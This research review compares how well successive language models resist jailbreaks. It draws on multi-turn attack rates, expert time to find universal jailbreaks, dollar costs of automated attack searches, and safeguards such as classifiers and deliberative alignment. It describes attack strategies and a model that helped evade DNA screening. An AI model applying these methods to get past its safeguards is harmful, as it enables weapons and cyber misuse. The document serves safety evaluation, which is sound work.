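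The fall in outright refusals probably explains some of the additional mild ratings. GPT-4o gave most prompts a generic refusal, which left raters nothing to object to. GPT-5 almost never did this and usually gave a harmless reply that engaged with the request, in which a rater might find something slightly wrong. Among replies that weren't outright refusals, the share with any harm falls from 52% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, but rises from 12% to 19% for Claude. The adjusted figures show that GPT-4o's lower attack success rate depended on refusing most prompts, including about five in six image prompts by the researchers' estimate. They don't prove that GPT-5 is safer, because refusing is a good way to resist an attack.

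In Ford and colleagues' table, GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused outright far more often than either Claude model, and the Claude models mostly gave harmless answers. This contradicts the paper's explanation that Claude scored low on harm because it had the highest refusal rates in both rounds.

### A new set of raters

The raters apparently changed along with the models. Seventeen people rated the first round and 12 rated the second, and one of the paper's statistical analyses lists 29 participants, the sum of the two. If the second group was less tolerant of slightly dubious replies, every newer model would look worse for that reason alone.

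The evidence is mixed on whether the second group of raters was stricter. "Mildly harmful" ratings became more common for three of the four companies, as they would with stricter raters, but slightly less common for Alibaba. "Extremely harmful" ratings became less common for all four, which could mean that the second group avoided the top of the scale or that the worst replies had improved. The change in raters probably doesn't explain the missing refusals, since raters in the second round still marked 40% of Qwen Omni's replies as outright refusals.

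Raters also disagreed most often about whether a reply deserved a 1 or a 2, the scores that separate a failed attack from a successful one. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, ratings scored 0.94 for GPT-4o's replies and only 0.28 for GPT-5's. This measure can be low when nearly all the ratings are similar, and another that allows for the imbalance gave 0.93 for GPT-5. Even so, small differences in taste between the two groups could have changed whether many attacks counted as successful.

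The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between prompts and between individual raters. On text prompts, the estimated harmfulness was lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. It was slightly higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily. These estimates are rough because the fit did not fully converge, and because different people rated the old and new models, so no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of the models from that of the raters. Asking the second group to rate a sample of the older replies would have been an easy way to check whether the two groups rated differently.

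The increase for Claude is therefore the study's best evidence of a decline on text, though it is suggestive at most. It remains under a stricter threshold and after refusals are removed, but may not hold when the raters change. It is harder to dismiss because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse even though old prompts usually favour the newer model.

### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

Known attacks sometimes still work on a company's newer models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the safety organisation FAR.AI, sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unmodified jailbreak that had been written for the older DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media. It worked on 100% of their requests, which concerned cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used DeepSeek's official API and estimated that the attack took about 15 minutes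 of effort.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all the harmful requests when the researchers asked plainly, so it would have scored perfectly on a test without jailbreaks. GPT-4 showed a similar but much smaller gap between plain and disguised requests in 2023. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it could still give capable answers.

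Struppek and colleagues infer that any updates DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards did not address this jailbreak. By contrast, Franco found that fixed attacks using six published transformations almost never worked on the two Claude models. Fixed attacks fail on newer models because companies have done something to stop them, and some companies do more than others.

DeepSeek also publishes the model's weights, so the old jailbreak would still work on copies people have already downloaded, even if the company added a classifier to its own API.

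### Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a comparable test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 against their predecessors. The independent work on these models mostly measures other things.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol could break into a simulated company network on their own. The institute ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, not how hard their safeguards are to bypass. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That testing also differs from rerunning old attacks on a new model.

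SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to this kind of test because it compares successive models on the same task. An early version, whose refusals OpenAI later corrected, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion, and SecureBio warns that the advice could also apply to dangerous sequences. But SecureBio tested only whether the model refuses and didn't try to jailbreak it, so the results don't show how well the released model would resist persuasion or a tree-search attack.

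Any comparison of Gemini 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro will also depend on when researchers tested the older model. While finishing a separate test of biology refusals in 2026, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro begin to refuse almost 30% more of the hazardous requests within three months (*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*). Google had added API-level blocks, and the model answered harmless biology questions as readily as before.

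## How much effort does it take to break a recent model?

Breaking a recent model takes anywhere from a few minutes to many hours, depending on who developed the model, what the attacker wants from it and how much the attacker already knows. The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, so recording only whether a system breaks would not distinguish between them. Some testers therefore measure the effort a successful attack takes, in turns of conversation, hours of expert work or dollars.

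An attack's success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, and a badly chosen limit can hide a real difference between models. Suppose an attacker needs about 10 tries to break one model and about 400 to break its successor. The success rate against both will be near 100% if a test allows 5,000 tries and near zero if it allows only one. Recording how many tries each attack took will show that the newer model takes about 40 times as many to break.

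*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies this idea to computing power by adding up the calculations an attack needs. Within a single model, a successful attack took up to about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others. Larger models took much more computation to attack with methods that use a model's internal calculations, but hardly more with templates that need little computation. The result on templates matters more for hosted models, because users can't see the internal calculations.

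Turns, hours and dollars are measures of effort that suit different attackers. Counting turns shows how much an attacker gains by continuing a conversation after the first reply. Hours cover all of a person's work to find an attack, including thinking up new ideas. Dollars suit automated attacks, where a script runs the attack and the main expense is the model's replies.

### Single messages and conversations

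Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, many using a ready-made trick such as impersonation or a soft paraphrase. They also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to refusals and change approach. The table shows the attack success rates for nine of the models.

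| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
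| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 to single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Single-prompt scores alone would therefore understate the difference between the two models.

By contrast, conversations broke Amazon's Nova models less often than single prompts did. The number of turns alone can hardly explain this, because an attacker who can continue a conversation should do at least as well as one who has to stop after a single message. The two tests probably differed in other ways too. Cisco picked many of its prompts for their high success rates, and it didn't match each conversation with a single prompt making the same request. The ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 may therefore be partly due to different requests rather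 than the extra turns.

Conley and Chang also don't measure how many turns a successful attack needed. They report the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded, so an attack that worked on the second message counts the same as one that took many more.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged from 20% for Crescendo, the gradual escalation method, to 30% for role play. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

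In the same test, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on than with it off. That difference was about twice the largest change between successive releases in the study. A researcher who tested an old model with reasoning off and its successor with reasoning on could easily mistake the effect of the setting for an improvement in the new release.

### Successive releases in Cisco's test

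The 15 models include four pairs of successive releases. Cisco tested both models in each pair with the same kinds of attack, which avoids some of the problems of changing tests between generations. The last column gives the change with a 95% confidence interval, calculated using Cisco's method and assuming that each model faced an equal share of the attacks, about 466.

| Older model | Newer model | Older multi-turn rate | Newer multi-turn rate | Change in points |
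|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 23.50% | 24.68% | +1.2 (−4.3 to +6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.16% | 16.20% | +5.0 (+0.6 to +9.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.97% | 13.36% | +0.4 (−4.0 to +4.7) |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | 28.87% | 7.89% | −21.0 (−25.8 to −16.2) |

Only Amazon's newer model was clearly harder to break. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of improvement, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have been slightly easier to break than its predecessor.

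The intervals are probably too narrow, because attacks from the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, with an average of 4.8 attacks in each. If all the attacks in a conversation always had the same result, the intervals would be about 2.2 times as wide. The change for Claude Opus could then be due to chance, but Amazon's gain would still be clear.

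The success rate of single prompts fell from 4.74% for GPT-5.2 to 2.74% for GPT-5.4, a drop too large to put down to chance with 2,006 prompts per model. OpenAI had apparently made the newer model better at refusing prepared prompts, but not at resisting an attacker who keeps going. The same thing happened with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when updates stopped shared templates but did little against prompts written for each target.

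The smaller GPT-5.4 models resisted multi-turn attacks better than the main one. These attacks succeeded on 12.18% of attempts against GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.61% against GPT-5.4 Nano, about half the rate for GPT-5.4. This may be because a more capable model is better at following an attacker's line of thought through a long conversation, but the study didn't test this.

Conley and Chang call their work a snapshot and warn that the ranking could change with a new run or more attacks. They took the success labels from an existing dataset without judging the replies again, and they don't report how often the judges agreed. They also tested the models without the instructions and filters that a developer might add. Cisco benefits commercially when buyers worry about these attacks, and the report's subtitle, in which frontier models "collapse" under iterative pressure, fits Gemini 3 Pro much better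 than the Claude models. But the report also includes Amazon's results, which a company that wanted only to alarm its customers would have had little reason to publish.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is much harder than getting a single harmful reply. To count, the jailbreak must work across a range of malicious requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

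In its December 2025 trends report, the institute compared how long experts took to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. Once found, a jailbreak worked about equally well on either system.

This is the best-known evidence that safeguards have improved, but it is only one comparison. The institute didn't name the systems or say whether they came from the same company or whether one replaced the other. Computer Weekly nevertheless reported the result as an increase "across multiple model generations". The gain is probably larger for biological misuse than for most other subjects, because it is one of the most heavily defended.

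The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding the publicly known vulnerability that the experts used to break the older system. For the newer system, the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. The 40-fold difference therefore reflects both the failure of the known attack and the hours spent finding a replacement. If the team hadn't known about the public attack, the older system might also have taken hours to break. Blocking public attacks is still an improvement, because real attackers can search the internet for them.

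Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, called time "a pretty rough metric" and gave several other comparisons:

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| System, with releases six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Subject, on the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
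| Provider, among recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The time needed to break one model varied about 30-fold between subjects, almost as much as it differed between the two releases. An attacker who wanted help with something other than biology could therefore have broken a well-defended model in about the time it took to break the older system. The UK AI Security Institute explains that companies may design a monitoring model for a single kind of misuse, which leaves other kinds much easier to get help with. Protection was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

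The effort also depends on the type of access. Models with published weights took the experts about as little time to break as hosted models from the less careful providers. A customer who can retrain a hosted model through the provider's API, or use a version without some of the filters, may find weaknesses that an ordinary user can't.

### Newer results from the institute

The institute has since tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests and found a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reported in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

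Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for subjects outside biology in 2025. This may mean OpenAI had extended its stronger defences to cover hacking requests. But Davies didn't name the model or say which requests took 10 minutes, so the figures may not be comparable.

The evidence for GPT-5.6 is less precise. According to the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI wrote in its system card that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks apparently did not reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks.

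These results don't show whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5. "Within hours" could mean two hours or twenty, and the UK AI Security Institute was testing versions that OpenAI was still changing. The institute's list of red-team posts up to late November 2026 included no newer version of the 10-minute and 7-hour comparison.

### What $58 buys

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. The researchers, most of them from FAR.AI, tested models on requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. They wrote 72 requests for each.

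The researchers built their attacks from 67 published or home-made components. Each attack used one of 23 basic strategies to carry the request and could add other components, such as a persona, an encoding or a prepared follow-up message. A script chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. All 1,500 attacks were fixed, meaning they did not change in response to the model's replies.

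The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests from each domain. It stayed in the test for a domain if it worked on at least four of them.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
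3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and applied the 75% threshold.

These were the results for the four main models in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
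| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The $58 is an average over many discoveries. It comes from dividing the money spent on the random search by the 63 jailbreaks found, which implies a total of roughly $3,700. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and several of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works:

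cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success

In this calculation, the attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests each remaining combination in 103 attempts, enough to be reasonably sure that it meets the 75% threshold. The estimate rises if the successful combinations are near-duplicates, because there are then fewer distinct ideas to find.

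By this method, in four of the five domains, Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. Neither had a universal jailbreak in the fifth domain, biology. The models rank in the same order as before, but Grok 4.5's weakest domain is different. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber requests and calls that its weakest domain. In the fuller calculation, the cyber figure is $206, the highest of the four.

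The announcement also says the $58 attack drew out harmful information in every domain. This conflicts with the technical report, which found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology and required success in only one domain for the headline count.

The result for biology is less certain than it looks, because the automated judges missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in that domain when checked against human labels. If they missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67% and fall short of the threshold. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, since ten expert combinations passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. But some attacks may well have failed the test only because the judges missed some of their successes.

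Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers checked 100 replies from each of two older models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks in the final labels.

Timm and colleagues also tested the predecessors of three of the models. The expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in biology and none for Grok 4.5, so resistance in biology seems to have improved. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more, and the random search found more of them overall. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors had none, so the test was too easy for these models and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8.

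### The $14,000 bound

Timm and colleagues estimated the minimum an attacker would probably have to spend to find a jailbreak, since their failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 would work. An attacker choosing combinations the same way should therefore expect to try at least about 330 before finding one that works. Multiplying that by the cost of testing each combination gave a minimum of about $14,200.

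This is a minimum for one toolkit, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who uses different components, chooses them more cleverly or revises prompts after each refusal. The researchers left out attacks that learn from the model's replies because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. One of these is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

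Other testers have broken these two models. The institute jailbroke GPT-5.6 before the model launched, and OpenAI says it dealt with the jailbreaks reported to it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June, before Anthropic added its new classifier. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model, according to CybersecAsia. These results don't contradict the leaderboard, but a person using another method might have spent much less than $14,000.

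The figure is also rougher than it appears. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the companies charge different prices. They also give it both for an attacker who does a quick test first and for one who runs the full test on every combination. But for Gemini's chemistry requests, the quick test cut the estimated cost from about $3,300 to $307.

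The minimum therefore seems to assume that the attacker pays for a full test of almost every combination. On a well-defended model, nearly all of them should fail after eight attempts instead of 103. The researchers' formula would then give a minimum of about $1,100. This is still about 19 times the $58 for Grok 4.5, so the ranking holds, but the claim that the costs differ by more than a hundredfold depends on the higher figure.

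### What the units leave out

The time it takes to break a model depends on who is attacking it. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own team, and a team that has broken several models from one company will know where to look on the next. Davies also said that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's team came up with more sophisticated attacks. A model that takes as long to break in 2026 as another did in 2025 may therefore have better safeguards, because the attackers have become more skilled.

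Luck also affects the result when there is only one search per system. If two systems were equally hard to break, and the experts had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute they spent on either, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 1 in 20 pairs of searches. The gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is poor evidence that the true difference was 40-fold rather than 10-fold or 100-fold. Several teams working separately on both systems would give a much better estimate.

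A dollar figure is easier to reproduce, because anyone with the toolkit can run the same search. But FAR.AI's figures cover only the price of the replies, not the wages of the people who built the toolkit. Timm and colleagues warn that, for attackers without the toolkit, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as actual prices. If a company halves its API prices, the cost of jailbreaking its model also halves, even if its safeguards haven't changed.

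FAR.AI's estimate doesn't include the risk of an account ban either. At eight attempts each, 330 combinations would take more than 2,600 harmful requests, and a provider that watches for repeated violations might well notice. The attacker would then have to find new accounts or spread the requests out. This adds work to a long search but barely affects someone who succeeds on the third message of a conversation.

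Even a rough measure of effort can show progress that a record of which systems were broken would miss. An attacker who gives up after an hour would have broken the institute's older system but probably not the newer one. A search that takes hours or thousands of requests also gives the provider more chances to detect it.

The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak protects a model only while the jailbreak stays secret. Once it is shared, anyone with a copy can use it with almost no effort until the provider blocks it. The public jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed no changes, so anyone with API access could have used it.

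## What made newer models harder to attack?

The evidence is best for added classifiers, because Anthropic has tested the same model with and without them and found that they stopped most jailbreaks. Training models to reason about safety rules and faster fixes for reported attacks probably helped too, but it is harder to say by how much. Greater general ability seems to have helped little by itself, and it also gives attackers better tools.

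### Training a model to reason about its rules

In earlier methods of refusal training, people or models use a developer's written rules only to label replies as good or bad, and the model being trained has to work out the rules from those labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some jailbreaks and needless refusals to this indirect teaching, and others to models having no time to think about borderline requests before answering.

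Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's attempt to fix both problems. The company used it on its o-series models, beginning with o1, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives a model safety-related prompts along with the text of the relevant rules, and collects the reasoning and the answers. Another model, which can also see the rules, scores the results so that OpenAI can discard the bad ones.
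3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The model has to produce reasoning that refers to rules it can no longer see, so it learns what they say as well as how to apply them.
4. It trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

Nobody has to write or label answers by hand, so the company can produce as much training data as it likes.

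OpenAI's example is a request written in a simple cipher. o1 decodes the text in its reasoning, identifies an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023 that models would become vulnerable to more disguises as they became able to decode them. The example suggests that the same ability can help a model resist, since it can also reason about why the user disguised the request. OpenAI chose the example, so it may not be typical, but it does show that this kind of training depends on a fairly capable model.

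OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at avoiding harmful answers, including on the StrongREJECT jailbreaks, and also more willing to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The gain therefore didn't come from refusing more of everything. In its o1 system card, OpenAI called the o1 family its most robust models to date. o1 needs more computing because it generates its reasoning before it answers, though the announcement doesn't include a figure for this.

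These comparisons are between whole models, and o1 differed from GPT-4o in more than its safety training. It also reasoned before answering, which might have helped it resist attacks even without the rules. In Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, which suggests that reasoning helps. OpenAI credits training for recent gains, including GPT-6 Astra's on cybersecurity jailbreaks, but other changes between releases could also explain them.

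### Classifiers around the model

Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic developed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content to allow and the content to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals.

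A model without refusal training then writes example requests and replies for both lists. The researchers have these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and also ask a model to invent new attacks. They add harmless text from contractors to train the classifiers to recognize ordinary use. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the lists and generate new examples.

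The first version used two classifiers. An input classifier checked the prompt, and an output classifier checked the reply as the model wrote it. After every token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Because the classifier didn't need the complete reply first, users could still read an answer as it appeared.

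Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports the most direct test of any cause considered here. Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. The model was the same, so the classifiers must have made the difference. But they were built to block information about chemical weapons, and the jailbreaks were fixed, so the result is little evidence of how well classifiers would work on other subjects or against an attacker who adapts.

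Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In the first trial, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. No participant got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which probably helped it resist the attacks.

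The system did worse in a public trial in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some help, because an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

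Running the model with the improved classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running it alone. The refusal rate was also 0.38 percentage points higher, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but that difference could be due to chance.

### A cheaper second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the first design, which judged prompts and replies separately. Attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The new "exchange classifier" reads the reply together with the prompt, but uses about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. The researchers therefore added a less compute-intensive check that decides which conversations need the exchange classifier.

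In the final system, that check is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the main model's internal calculations into a harm score. The model does those calculations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In the researchers' example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word won't stop a reply.

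When the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

About 5.5% of traffic gets this far. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

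| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Added computing (first generation = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is enormous. By Anthropic's estimate, the classifiers now add only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

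The gain in robustness is less certain, because the testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the first and final versions were equally easy to break, results at least this favourable to the final one would still occur about 15% of the time. The testers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts on the three newer versions combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the first. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time, but the questions and payments also changed between rounds.

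The results for universal jailbreaks were similar. Testers found four against the first generation, after an average of 27 hours each, and none against the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the paid programme did find some against the two-stage version, but it took them a lot of work and automated tools.

An attack that gets past the classifiers may still make the model's answers worse. Of the attacks that worked on the first generation of classifiers, one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

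Refusals fell by about a third between the two generations of Anthropic's classifiers when both are measured the same way, as in the table, though the final version refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in all refusals in a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the new classifiers flagged.

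The false-alarm rate is still very low, at one request in 2,000, but scientists will probably encounter false alarms more often than other users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic later had to loosen Fable 5's biology classifier because of such false alarms.

### Are smarter models safer by themselves?

The institute's testing has not shown that newer models are harder to attack mainly because they are smarter and can tell when someone is trying to misuse them. When Davies started in this field, some people expected smarter models to have that ability.

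*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, run by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents for prize money. The institute took a selection of the attacks and compared each model's resistance to them with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

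More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but a model's GPQA score would hardly help anyone guess how well it resists attacks. The R² of 0.097 means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

This result comes from one competition, and a correlation from a small group of models is very imprecise. With 20 models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.31 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.15 to 0.66. The contest also included image-based attacks and instructions hidden from the user, so the result isn't specific to text jailbreaks. The companies that built the models put very different amounts of work into safety, which could hide an effect of capability or make one appear where none exists.

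Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about safety tests in general in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely the results of each safety test correlated with that score. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer.

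| Test | Type of attack | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Misleading questions about a text | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes to words | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Templates that users shared online | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks from automated search | −42.8% |
| GCG | Added strings of text found by calculation | −28.4% |

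Ren and colleagues summarise this as a difference between "static" tests, whose results follow capability, and "dynamic" ones, whose results don't. But more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting the shared templates, which are completely fixed. The TAP and GCG prompts were also fixed in this study, because the researchers reused prompts prepared in advance instead of running a new search on each model. The table therefore doesn't show that smarter models resist fixed attacks and remain open to adaptive ones.

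The table divides better by how each attack works. The tests in the first three rows are designed to make a model misread something, which more capable models do less often. A jailbreak works when the model understands the request but answers it anyway, so reading better doesn't prevent it.

This partly explains why easy attacks lose their effect first. Clumsy tricks that depend on confusing the model should stop working as models improve, with no special effort from the developer. But shared templates most likely stop working because developers collect them and train against them, as Sharma and colleagues did with known jailbreak styles.

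### More capable attackers

Anyone can use a more capable model to write attacks, too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They removed the refusals from 22 models with published weights so that the models would write jailbreaks, then used them to attack 29 target models, including hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each of the more than 600 pairs, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The attack methods were PAIR, TAP, persuasion and Crescendo.

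Attackers' success rate rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics, which makes sense if much of jailbreaking is persuasion.

Success depended on the gap between attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues first convert each MMLU-Pro score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For a typical target, the attack success rate (ASR) then follows this curve:

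log-odds of ASR = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

According to the formula, an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro will succeed on about 8% of requests against a target that scores 80%. An attacker that scores 80% will succeed on about 31%, and one that scores 90% on about 65%. A hosted model can therefore become less secure over its lifetime because someone releases a stronger model with published weights, even if the hosted model itself hasn't changed.

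The same formula implies that more capable targets are harder for any given attacker to break, which seems to contradict the institute's result. Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between a target's capability and the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it, compared with the institute's 0.097.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. The strongest attacker in Panfilov and colleagues' study scored only about 62% on MMLU-Pro, so the most capable targets faced much weaker attackers, while the institute's attacks came from skilled people. The targets also ranged from very small models to OpenAI's o3, and a relationship is easier to see over a wide range. The companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, in which case the training would explain the resistance attributed to capability.

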